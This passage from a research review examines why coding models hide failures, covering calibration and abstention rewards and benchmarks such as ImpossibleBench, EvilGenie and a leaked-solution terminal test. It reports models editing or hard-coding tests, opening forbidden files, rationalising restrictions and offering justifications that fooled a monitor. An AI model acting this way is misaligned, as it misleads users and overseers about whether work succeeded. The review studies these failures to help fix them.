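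adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model stated 90% confidence. An answer that scores one point below average loses 0.8 if the model stated 90% confidence, but gains 0.6 if it stated 20%.

Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 20,480 prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. They tested the models on six sets of questions, none of them about code. The table shows Llama's results on commonsense questions that it answered without written reasoning.

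| Training | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.173 | 76.4% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 77.1% |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 77.0% |

The loss of accuracy was small elsewhere too, although PPO-C lowered Llama's score on professional-knowledge questions by about 2.5 points. The improvement in ECE may overstate the benefit. On science questions, PPO-M cut Mistral's ECE from 0.097 to 0.011, but the model had mostly learned to state its average accuracy. Its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, falling from 0.55 to 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

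This kind of repair could discourage an agent from writing "Fixed, your script now works" after a doubtful fix. But it can't make the reward model better at detecting a swallowed exception, because the original preferences still determine which answer is rated better. If the reward model gives a hidden failure an above-average score, PPO-C raises the reward further when the agent expresses high confidence.

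### A scoring rule for stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid that problem on questions with a known answer by checking the answer directly. Their method, RLCR, has the model reason, answer and then state its confidence, and it rewards all of this together:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 or 0.

| | States 90% | States 20% |
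|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Wrong answer | −0.81 | −0.04 |

If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. Some earlier methods rewarded only the accuracy of the stated confidence, so a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

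Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They separately trained the model on 15,000 maths problems, and tested each version on other subjects.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
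| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The HotpotQA result is more relevant to code because the missing paragraphs resemble a missing file or column. RLCR's confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.69, while ordinary training scored at chance level. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. But RLCR doesn't reward a model for declining to answer, so the model gives a doubtful answer and reports low confidence in it.

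Researchers disagree about whether calibration rewards reduce accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that RLCR made Qwen3 8B noticeably less accurate at competition maths than ordinary training did. But ordinary training raised the model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made its overconfidence worse. They argue that, in an overconfident model, improving accuracy and improving calibration pull the parameters in opposing directions.

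Ma and colleagues' alternative, DCPO, gives separate rewards to the reasoning and to the few tokens that state the confidence. It also compares the stated confidence with the success rate of a group of attempts, which is a steadier target than one result. Across five maths benchmarks, DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary training and beat RLCR's by 4.3%. Its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 before training. They report that it also gave the best calibration on code generation without losing accuracy.

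This separation is a drawback when the goal is to reduce hidden failures, because the calibration reward trains only how the model states its confidence, and the program is still rewarded only for passing the tests. Error handling could improve only indirectly, through the parameters that both parts of the answer share.

### Paying for an honest stop

A more direct fix is to reward the model for stopping. *TIAR* (2026) describes a simple scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for stopping and −1 for a wrong answer. Like the benchmark penalties, this sets a threshold, so answering scores better than stopping on average only when the chance of success is above 50%. *TIAR* criticises using one threshold for every task, because tasks differ in difficulty, and proposes a reward for stopping that changes with the model's success rate.

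*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains separate answering policies for different penalties, so developers can choose how cautious the model is. It also describes Abstain-R1, which rewards a model for declining an unanswerable question and correctly explaining what information is missing. In the missing-column example, the model would have to name the column. *When to Answer and When to Defer* (2026) is so far only a proposal for training code models to abstain and then use tools to recover.

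The size of the payment is hard to get right, as Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show with a task about judging code. They gave a model short Python functions, half of which contained one deliberate fault. The model could answer "correct", which earned b with no check, or "buggy" with an input that exposed the fault, which earned r if a program confirmed it. Calling a faulty function correct is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only when the input works, which happens with probability p, so honesty pays better on average when

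p × r / b > 1

Before this training, the model, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts. If a bluff and a working input were each worth 1 point, bluffing would score 1 point and answering honestly would average 0.735. A working input would have to be worth at least 1.36 points for honesty to score as well as bluffing.

The rule predicted the outcome fairly well. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in habitual bluffing, whether on code or on two other kinds of task, though code runs just above 1 became almost entirely dishonest before they recovered. Raising the reward for honesty helped only up to a point. At a ratio of 2, both code models recognised correct functions about as often as before. At 3, they wrongly flagged about half of the correct functions, recognising only 45% and 52% of them as correct.

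Needless stopping appeared in their experiment on school maths, where the model could respond "I don't know" for a guaranteed reward. Qwen2.5 1.5B was right on about 70% of the problems it answered, so declining became the better choice once its reward exceeded about 0.7 of the reward for a correct answer. When the reward for declining was too high, the trained model declined at least 80% of new problems, including many it could presumably have solved.

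These are small models, and judging a function is easier to score than writing one. Still, the results suggest that a developer should reward a model for stopping when a program can verify its reason, as with the counterexamples. A short script can check a claim that `index_value` is missing by reading the file's columns. A claim that the request is too vague is much harder to check, and rewarding it every time would encourage the model to make it too often.

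A developer can also reward the model for honestly reporting any shortcuts after it finishes the work, an approach that OpenAI has pursued under the name "confessions". This reward needs to be separate from the reward for the work itself. Suppose the model writes a program that swallows an exception, passes a weak test and earns 1 point. If admitting the shortcut cancels the point, the model scores higher by not admitting it. If the developer rewards the report separately, admitting it doesn't lower the model's score, but the model still earns the point for swallowing the exception. The model might then learn to write the same code and admit it. The failure would be visible to a user who reads the report but hidden from any program that uses the output.

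### Rewarding a model's own certainty

Developers who lack good tests sometimes reward a model for being confident, hoping that confident answers are more often right. Unlike a scoring rule, this reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct. One version averages the log-probability of the tokens in the response, so the reward is higher when the model writes text to which it already assigns high probability.

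In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared four intrinsic rewards for certainty with an ordinary test-based reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming-contest problems and tested it on LiveCodeBench. Rewarding certainty helped at first. The best of the four rewards reached 16.6% correct after 30 training steps, compared with 15.4% after 100 steps for the test-based reward. Scores for all four then levelled off or declined, and the worst fell to 9.3% by step 200.

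Jin and colleagues' measurements show how the collapse happened. Responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer, because the model could easily become certain by giving short answers with little reasoning. Its certainty rose for correct and incorrect programs alike, so certainty became a worse guide to which ones worked, and prolonged training reinforced wrong code along with right code. Switching back to the test-based reward after 50 steps brought the model to 15.1%, but switching back after 105 steps brought it only to 12.0%. They also tried models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that size affected when the collapse began and how severe it was.

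They didn't count hidden failures, but a reward for likely text could plausibly favour stock phrases such as an empty exception handler.

Running the code gives a better signal. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had one model write both programs and tests, ran every program against every test, and rewarded the programs that a selection rule identified as likely to be correct. This improved Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's code generation by 14.5% over the original model without any human-written tests. Fixed selection rules became less reliable as the model changed, and correcting them with as few as ten labelled problems raised the gain to 21.6%.

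The method could still reward a bad practice that the selected programs share, such as returning 0 for a missing value, because it gives tests credit for agreeing with those programs. The labelled problems would correct this only if some of them involved missing values.

### From stated confidence to error handling

None of these studies counts swallowed exceptions or invented defaults after the training, so they don't test whether better calibration reduces them. Better confidence scores don't guarantee a reduction either, because a model can state 20% confidence and still write `df["new_column"] = df.index + 1`. A low score warns a user who sees it but doesn't identify the error, and a script that runs overnight will save the false values regardless of the score.

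The RLCR formula shows how weak the incentive is. The table gives the average reward for a model that states its true chance of passing. It counts an honest stop as a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

| Situation | Honest stop | Row numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Strict test, no chance of passing | 0 | 0 |
| Strict test, 20% chance that the user meant row numbers | 0 | 0.04 |
| Weak test that row numbers always pass | 0 | 1 |

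When the reward also depends on the model's stated confidence, stopping with a clear error never earns more than returning a substitute value. If the test is strict and the model can't pass it, the model has no reason to prefer the error, as long as it admits that the code won't work. If the test is weak, the model earns the full reward for returning the substitute and stating 100% confidence in it.

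Calibrated confidence can still help if a system uses it to decide whether to give an answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* does this by applying a cutoff to RLCR's stated confidence. With a cutoff of 50%, a coding tool would withhold row numbers that the model rated 20% likely to be correct and tell the user that it had no reliable answer. That would prevent the hidden failure even if the model had learned nothing about error handling. It would not work for a model trained on the weak test, because that model's confidence in the row numbers would be close to 100%.

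The best evidence that the behaviour can be fixed comes from changing what the reward checks. When Wen and colleagues replaced their two easy tests with the full set, their model wrote more correct programs, and its incorrect ones misled people far less often. However, those incorrect programs mostly contained ordinary bugs. Khursheed and colleagues found that rewarding a model for following honesty rules in conversation did not reduce its cheating on code, which is a reason for caution about training honesty in general. A reward for honest error handling probably has to apply to coding tasks in which something goes wrong.

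## Whether models hide failures they have detected

Rewarding a model for stopping and admitting failure can work only if the model can tell when to stop, and whether it can depends on which explanation is right. If a model lacks context, or if its first tokens commit it to an approach, it will usually hide a failure without noticing. If benchmark scoring or training rewards are responsible, the model may often notice the failure and continue because continuing has led to higher scores or rewards. Imitation of public code is consistent with either case, since programmers discard errors both knowingly and out of habit.

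Evidence that a model detected a failure and hid it narrows down the explanations more than evidence that it detected nothing. Hiding a detected failure is hard to explain by missing context or token-by-token generation alone. A model that never detects its failures is compatible with all five explanations, even training on weak tests, because that training could reinforce `except: pass` until the model writes it automatically. Here, a model has detected a failure if it describes the problem, writes code that makes sense only as a response to it, or reports it when given a way to do so.

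### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) turned ordinary coding problems into impossible tasks by making the tests contradict the written instructions. To create these contradictions, Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests in one of two ways, shown here for a function that doubles a number.

```python
# One-off: one expected value changed
assert double(2) == 5   # originally 4

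# Conflicting: a contradictory check added
assert double(2) == 4
assert double(2) == 5
```

The agents could read and edit the test files. They had up to ten submissions, and after each one they learned which tests had failed. They were instructed to stop if they found a flawed test, explain the flaw and leave the tests alone. The cheating rate is the share of tasks on which an agent passed every test, and the ideal rate is zero.

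The benchmark has 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each in a one-off and a conflicting version. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests against the original accepted fix and against unchanged code, and discarded any version that passed with either. This removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They did not do this check for LiveCodeBench, which provides no standard solutions.

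The check shows only that one particular fix fails. In one published example, the task is to make an error message name a missing attribute, `random_attr`, and the added check looks for a property name, `prop`. Pytest, the testing tool, searches for each name anywhere in the message, so a message that mentioned both would pass without cheating. Some passes counted as cheating may therefore be legitimate.

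Zhong and colleagues tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini), three Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1) and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only three of the 103 one-off LiveCodeBench problems (2.9%). Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and o3 on 49%. The average for all the models on those tasks was 38%.

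Stronger models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. The measure could explain part of this trend because it counts only successful cheating. A weak model that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that stops honestly.

### Signs that a model noticed the contradiction

The conflicting tasks are better evidence of detection than the one-off tasks. A model that passes a one-off test may be treating the test as correct and the description as mistaken. In a conflicting task, two checks contradict each other, and an ordinary function normally can't satisfy both because it returns the same output for the same input. To pass both, a model generally has to edit the tests or write code that behaves inconsistently.

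Some models wrote programs that contained values that counted as equal to anything, changed their behaviour between calls or recognised a particular test. In one program, GPT-5 commented that a value should equal any string to satisfy the tests. A model probably could not write that comment without having identified the conflict in some form.

The effect of task difficulty supports the same conclusion. The models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. If they cheated mainly because the work was beyond them, they should have cheated more on the hard tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent needs to understand a codebase before it can find a way to cheat.

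But detection doesn't always lead to concealment. When the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder successfully cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a faulty assertion and added a comment explaining why the original could not hold. It disobeyed its instructions, but anyone who read the change would learn of the problem. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), whose *EvilGenie* benchmark has mostly solvable problems, point out that correcting a wrong test is arguably desirable. The cheating rate therefore overstates how often these models hide a failure.

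In a more misleading case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did the opposite of what a task asked and justified it as backward compatibility (continued support for older settings). Claude Opus 4, which was monitoring for cheating, accepted this justification. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether Opus 4.1 made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. Their monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where a plausible justification is harder to check.

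### Prompts, feedback and a way to stop

Small changes to the set-up had large effects on some models.

| Change | Conflicting tasks from | Model | Cheating rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt replaces a looser one | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| | LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
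| Option to flag the task for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Repeated submissions with feedback | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The most striking fall, from 92% to 1%, provides little evidence about detection. The loosest of the four prompts told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible when the two conflict. A second prompt dropped the demand to pass the tests but gave no instructions for handling a flawed one. A third told the model to examine the tests critically and to put a correct implementation ahead of passing flawed tests. The strictest also told it to stop, and not to tailor its code to the tests. A model could cheat less under the stricter prompts because it looked for the contradiction, or because they made clear whether to follow the specification or the tests.

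The strict prompt helped much less on SWE-bench. With 349 tasks, GPT-5's 12-point fall is very unlikely to be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.1's 5-point fall could be if the two sets of runs were independent.

The option to flag a task for a human is more informative. The strict prompt already told the agents to look for flawed tests and stop if they found any, but the program running them required a fixed number of turns. An agent that said it was stopping got another message saying that its code had failed. Zhong and colleagues then let agents submit a fixed phrase that flagged the task and ended the run at once. GPT-5's cheating rate fell by 45 percentage points, or about 157 tasks. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only a little, so the models were not flagging everything.

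GPT-5 could therefore recognise many of these contradictions well enough to report them, but without the flag it often worked around them. This is the best behavioural evidence that a coding model sometimes carries on despite a problem it has detected or could easily detect. It also suggests that some hidden failures depend on the interface. Twiss's request for code without commentary similarly gave GPT-5 no obvious way to stop, although it could still have raised an error.

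The flag had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The model may not have recognised the contradictions as reasons to stop, or it may have considered editing the test a proper fix. The rates alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Feedback made cheating more common, which fits the idea that models cheat after their honest attempts fail. It also raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, so removing feedback to reduce cheating would also lose some correct solutions. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but lowered ordinary performance. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, but some agents still found other ways to cheat.

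### Why a contradictory test is not a swallowed exception

Working around a contradictory test and swallowing an exception both produce code that looks successful, but a model could handle one situation well and the other badly. An agent in *ImpossibleBench* has two conflicting statements of what the user wants and chooses the one that affects its score. In the missing-column example, the user has made only one request, and no test contradicts it.

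Exploiting tests and swallowing exceptions can also differ in timing. An agent facing a contradictory test sees the failure before it writes the workaround. But a programmer or a model often writes an exception handler before there is any failure to detect, and the handler hides an error weeks later. To connect the two behaviors, researchers would have to measure both in the same models and see whether those that exploit tests more also swallow more exceptions.

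Sensitivity to prompts also doesn't reveal which training stage produced the habit. A base model continues its prompt with similar text, so different instructions would change its output. A model trained to follow instructions should respond to a clearer one. A model rewarded for passing tests could have learned to treat passing them as the goal unless told otherwise. Khursheed and colleagues showed that rewards can raise the rate of test exploitation, but not that they did so in GPT-5.

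One clue comes from Zhong and colleagues, who found that agents on SWE-bench cheated more with a fuller set of tools than with only a command line. They suspect that developers do most post-training with the fuller set. But the fuller set also improved ordinary performance, so it may only have made it easier to cheat successfully.

### Difficult problems and faulty tests

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues studied how agents behave when a problem has a correct solution that they may not find. They gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems with visible tests that the agents could edit. The main comparison also used held-out tests. Nine problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the description. The study did not vary the instructions, so it can't show whether a warning reduces the behaviour.

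| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but wrong, 145 clear problems | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded test answers, clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Partial method presented as a solution, clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded test answers, nine ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

When the tests were sound but the problem was too hard, GPT-5 nearly always submitted an honest attempt that failed visibly. It hard-coded answers to the tests on four of the nine problems where the tests were faulty. The sample is small, but the contrast suggests that the high cheating rates in *ImpossibleBench* depend partly on the tests being faulty, so they don't show that models cheat whenever they can't solve a problem.

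Claude Sonnet 4's partial solutions are closer to the hidden failures this report covers. Some of them solve small inputs correctly but return a made-up fixed value, such as 0, for large ones. Such a program can pass if 0 happens to be right in most of the tests. Most of Sonnet 4's partial solutions failed the visible tests, but 2.1% of its submissions on clear problems were partial solutions that passed every test, including the held-out ones.

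Gabor and colleagues also tested newer models with a common set of tools and found no significant overall trend in the rate of exploitation over time, though the rate fell in later releases of Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that the benchmark stayed fixed while the models improved, so the behaviour may have moved to harder problems.

### Warnings in terminal tasks

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) tested warnings directly, on newer models. The study used 89 command-line tasks and placed a folder called `admin` in each agent's workspace, containing the reference solution and the scoring tests. Software recorded every time an agent opened these files, so no judge had to interpret what it had done.

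Each model attempted the tasks under five conditions. The agent received no warning in the first and progressively more information about the leak in the other four. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacks" | "Avoid using a leak" | "Don't access solutions or tests" | "Don't read `admin`" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
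| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The column headings paraphrase the prompts. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, and naming the type of leak reduced it much further. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a developer who knew about the leak would normally fix it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate instead rose after the general warning and again between the last two conditions, but with fewer than 90 runs in each condition, either rise could be due to chance.

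The rates without a warning call for caution because agents could have opened the files as part of ordinary exploration. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the note they print only describes the contents. In the general-warning condition, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, so many of these agents had not struggled for long before opening the files.

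The agents' own words are better evidence of detection. In one run with the general warning, Gemini considered whether the leaked solution was the forbidden shortcut and concluded that using it was "valid problem-solving, not circumvention." GLM-5.2, told not to read the folder's contents, reasoned that running the files might still be allowed. Both models recognised that a restriction might apply, then interpreted it in a way that let them continue.

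By contrast, Claude Opus 5, in a run without a warning, took the shortcut of using the leaked tests but said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. Copying a correct solution also produces a working program, so these results measure whether models respect limits more than whether they hide failures.

Roth and colleagues also ran the two older benchmarks on every model in the table except Gemini. The four models cheated on 78% to 100% of the *ImpossibleBench* tasks they tried, but on at most 2% of those in *EvilGenie*. Roth and colleagues don't state which version of *ImpossibleBench* or which prompt they used, and GPT-5's rate ranged from 1% to 92% depending on the prompt, so these figures don't establish that newer models are worse. GLM-5.2 cheated least of the four on *ImpossibleBench* but opened the planted files most often, a reversal that a single general willingness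 to cheat would not produce.

### System cards for current models

Developers report some similar tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on impossible coding problems. Without a warning, Mythos Preview exploited 37.5% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 45.0%. With a warning, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%. All four figures are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per condition. If so, either model's improvement with the warning could be due to chance.

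The summary also covers impossible tasks in which a model operates a computer through its screen. A warning reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. As with Gemini, an instruction that helps one model may not help another.

OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a security task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around a refused permission, even when the task was otherwise impossible. Neither test measures hidden failures directly, because a model can stay within its permissions and still misreport what it achieved.

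OpenAI's internal evaluation of misleading claims about a model's abilities and available tools comes closer to measuring false reports of completion. Astra scored 4.2% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. The evaluation might cover an agent that says it ran tests when it had no way to run them, but it might not cover one that could have run them and didn't.

These are OpenAI's own tests, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Models can also behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, which makes a score of zero less reassuring.

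Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a less favourable finding, "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Opus 5 also made up factual claims slightly more often than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. If the model was already unsure when it answered, it could have reported its doubt, so more context is not the only remedy. The finding concerns answers in general, though, not code.

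The clearest single case comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, quoted by Taucher (2025) in the forum post *System card*. While working on a theorem-proving problem, the model determined in its scratchpad that the theorem could not be true, then produced a superficially reasonable solution anyway. Anthropic included the transcript in its review of the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. The transcript shows that a model can state that a task is impossible and still hide the failure, but one chosen example does not show how often this happens.

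Evidence from a model's scratchpad depends on the model writing its reasoning down. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If this trend continues, a scratchpad that doesn't mention a failure will become weaker evidence that the model didn't notice the failure.

### Signals inside the model

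Researchers can also look for signs of detection in the numbers a model computes before it writes anything. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions that had no answer or lacked the information needed to answer them. None of the questions involved writing code. The study covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and later two larger ones.

A model's next-token probabilities come from scores, and a higher score means a higher probability. Nguyen and colleagues separated tokens that begin an admission such as "I don't know" from all the others and calculated

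margin = highest score for an answering token − highest score for an abstaining token

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its most likely answering token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as its most likely abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

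In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Their processing distinguished the two types fairly well, but often not strongly enough to make them abstain.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for where this happens by treating the margin as a sum of contributions from individual parts of the model, which is approximately right because each part adds its output to a running total. They fitted an adjustable gate to each part to find which ones mattered to the decision. The resulting circuit contained a median of 5.2% of the parts. Those that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining, which often acted too weakly to reverse the decision.

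A small classifier that read only this circuit correctly judged whether to answer 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins and about 69% for the same kind of classifier reading an equal number of randomly chosen parts. The circuit therefore contained useful information that the models didn't fully use. This resembles what the reward and scoring explanations predict, but all ten models had been through post-training and the study didn't compare them with their base models, so it can't show whether rewards weakened the late signal or whether it was weak from the start.

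### Knowledge of failure or a correlate of it

A model can contain information about whether a question is answerable without knowing whether it is. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the margin separates the two types of question better than chance, the internal state it comes from must contain at least as much information about the difference. That would be true even if the information were only about distinctive wording in the unanswerable questions. The classifier beat the models' own decisions by an average of 6.9 points on two sets of questions it hadn't seen in training, so it had learned more than the quirks of one dataset. But the new questions could share some of the same cues.

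Changing the circuit is a stronger test than reading it. When Nguyen and colleagues moderately amplified the parts that promote abstaining, the share of unanswerable questions the models wrongly answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions they wrongly declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. The circuit influences the decision, but the nearly equal changes look more like a general increase in caution than a model acting on knowledge that a particular question has no answer.

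Surprisingly, when Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts that supposedly promote answering, most of the decisions that changed went from abstaining to answering. They conclude that these parts help separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so the circuit isn't simply divided into parts that promote answering and parts that suppress it. They describe the circuit as a partial account of the behaviour.

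The method could apply to a request like Twiss's, because the error message reaches the model before it writes any code. It is less suited to an agent that runs into a problem halfway through a project. It also covers only unanswerable questions, whereas ordinary bugs are closer to wrong answers to answerable ones.

A probe, meaning a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could in principle predict coding errors before anyone runs the program. Token probability is a cruder signal, and it predicted errors poorly in the older models that Spiess and colleagues tested. Even an accurate probe would not show that the model had detected the fault. Long functions and calls to rare libraries fail more often, so the probe could predict failure from the length or the library name while the model represented nothing about the fault itself. Stronger evidence would come from two requests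 that were identical except that one data file lacked a column the task required. If an internal signal changed with the file, and strengthening that signal made the model raise an error only when the column was missing, it would be reasonable to conclude that the model had detected the failure.

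## Experiments that would separate the explanations

The explanations also differ on when in training a model learns to carry on after detecting a failure. Even a reliable sign that the model had detected a failure would not show when that happened. The table shows how common hidden failures should be under each explanation. Within a column, the same letter marks the same prediction.

| Explanation | Base model | After post-training | Longer outputs | Missing facts supplied | Strong tests replace weak ones in training |
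|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Already common (A) | Little change (A) | Little change (A) | Little change (A) | Little change (A) |
| Token-by-token generation | Already common (A) | Rarer, if the model learns to revise | More common | Little change (A) | Little change (A) |
| Missing context | Already common (A) | Little change (A) | Little change (A) | Much rarer | Little change (A) |
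| Benchmark scoring | Less common (B) | More common (B) | Little change (A) | Little change (A) | Rarer (B) |
| Training rewards | Less common (B) | More common (B) | Little change (A) | Little change (A) | Rarer (B) |

The column on missing facts assumes that the task is impossible and that the facts reveal this. If the facts instead made the task solvable, the model would have no failure to hide, and every explanation would predict an improvement.

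The explanations based on benchmark scoring and training rewards make the same predictions, so no experiment on a model's behaviour can separate them. Someone would have to examine a developer's records of how it chose its training tasks and which checkpoint it released.

### Early evidence on timing

Two studies show that some of these behaviors already occurred in Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on code. In *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023), 24 people solved spreadsheet problems by typing requests, which Codex turned into Python. The participants saw the results but never the code.

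One participant asked for each astronaut's average flight hours per mission. Codex wrote out a list of 23 numbers instead of dividing the column of flight hours by the number of missions. According to the study's table of astronauts, 13 are right and 10 are wrong. Each wrong number is the astronaut's total hours divided by the wrong number of missions. Thomas Akers, for example, flew 814 hours over four missions, an average of 203.5, but Codex gave 407. When the participant spelled out the division, Codex wrote a formula.

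*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) found that Codex did nearly the opposite. In about 32,000 attempts at short Python problems, its code explicitly raised a `NotImplementedError` 253 times. One answer was only the comment "YOUR CODE HERE" and a line raising the error, although the task was just to find the two closest numbers in a list. These failures were visible, but they were hardly honest reports that a task couldn't be done, because the problems had solutions.

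Both results look like imitation. Tutorials often contain typed-in data, and teachers write "YOUR CODE HERE" in exercises for students to complete. In C#, Codex raised the equivalent error only five times, which suggests it had picked up a Python convention.

Neither study tested the same model at more than one stage of training, so neither shows when models begin to hide failures. Cassano and colleagues point out that the details of Codex's training set are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare the model's behavior with its data. The 253 errors could also come from very few problems, since Codex attempted each problem 200 times. Even if Codex learned from public code to invent data, rewards used to train newer models could have made them do it far more often.

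### Comparing checkpoints of one model

In *AIRA*, Parris proposes comparing two models. Comparing a longer series of checkpoints would show at which stage the behaviour changed. Researchers could give every checkpoint the same few hundred unfinished programs, each ending where the model has to decide what to do about an error.

```python
def read_price(row):
    try:
        return float(row["price"])
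    except KeyError:
```

The researchers would measure how often each checkpoint discards the error, returns an invented value or raises an error. As a control, they would add to each program the comment that a missing price means the item is free, which makes 0 the right answer. If the base model already hid errors as often as the finished one, post-training could not be the main cause. A sharp rise in hidden errors during training on test results would support the test version of the rewards explanation, and a rise during training on human preferences would support the approval version.

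Researchers have already done this for another behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think on the same 76 tasks for tendencies that would help a model pursue almost any goal. One checkpoint was saved after training on chosen examples, one after training on preferences, and the other 14 during or after training with automatically checked rewards. OLMo is useful for this work because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes training data as well as models.

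That series began after pretraining, but earlier checkpoints exist. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used eight checkpoints from the main pretraining run of OLMo-2 7B for its tests on code, the first after 5 billion tokens and the last after 3.9 trillion. A study of hidden failures would need the whole sequence of checkpoints from a single generation of the model.

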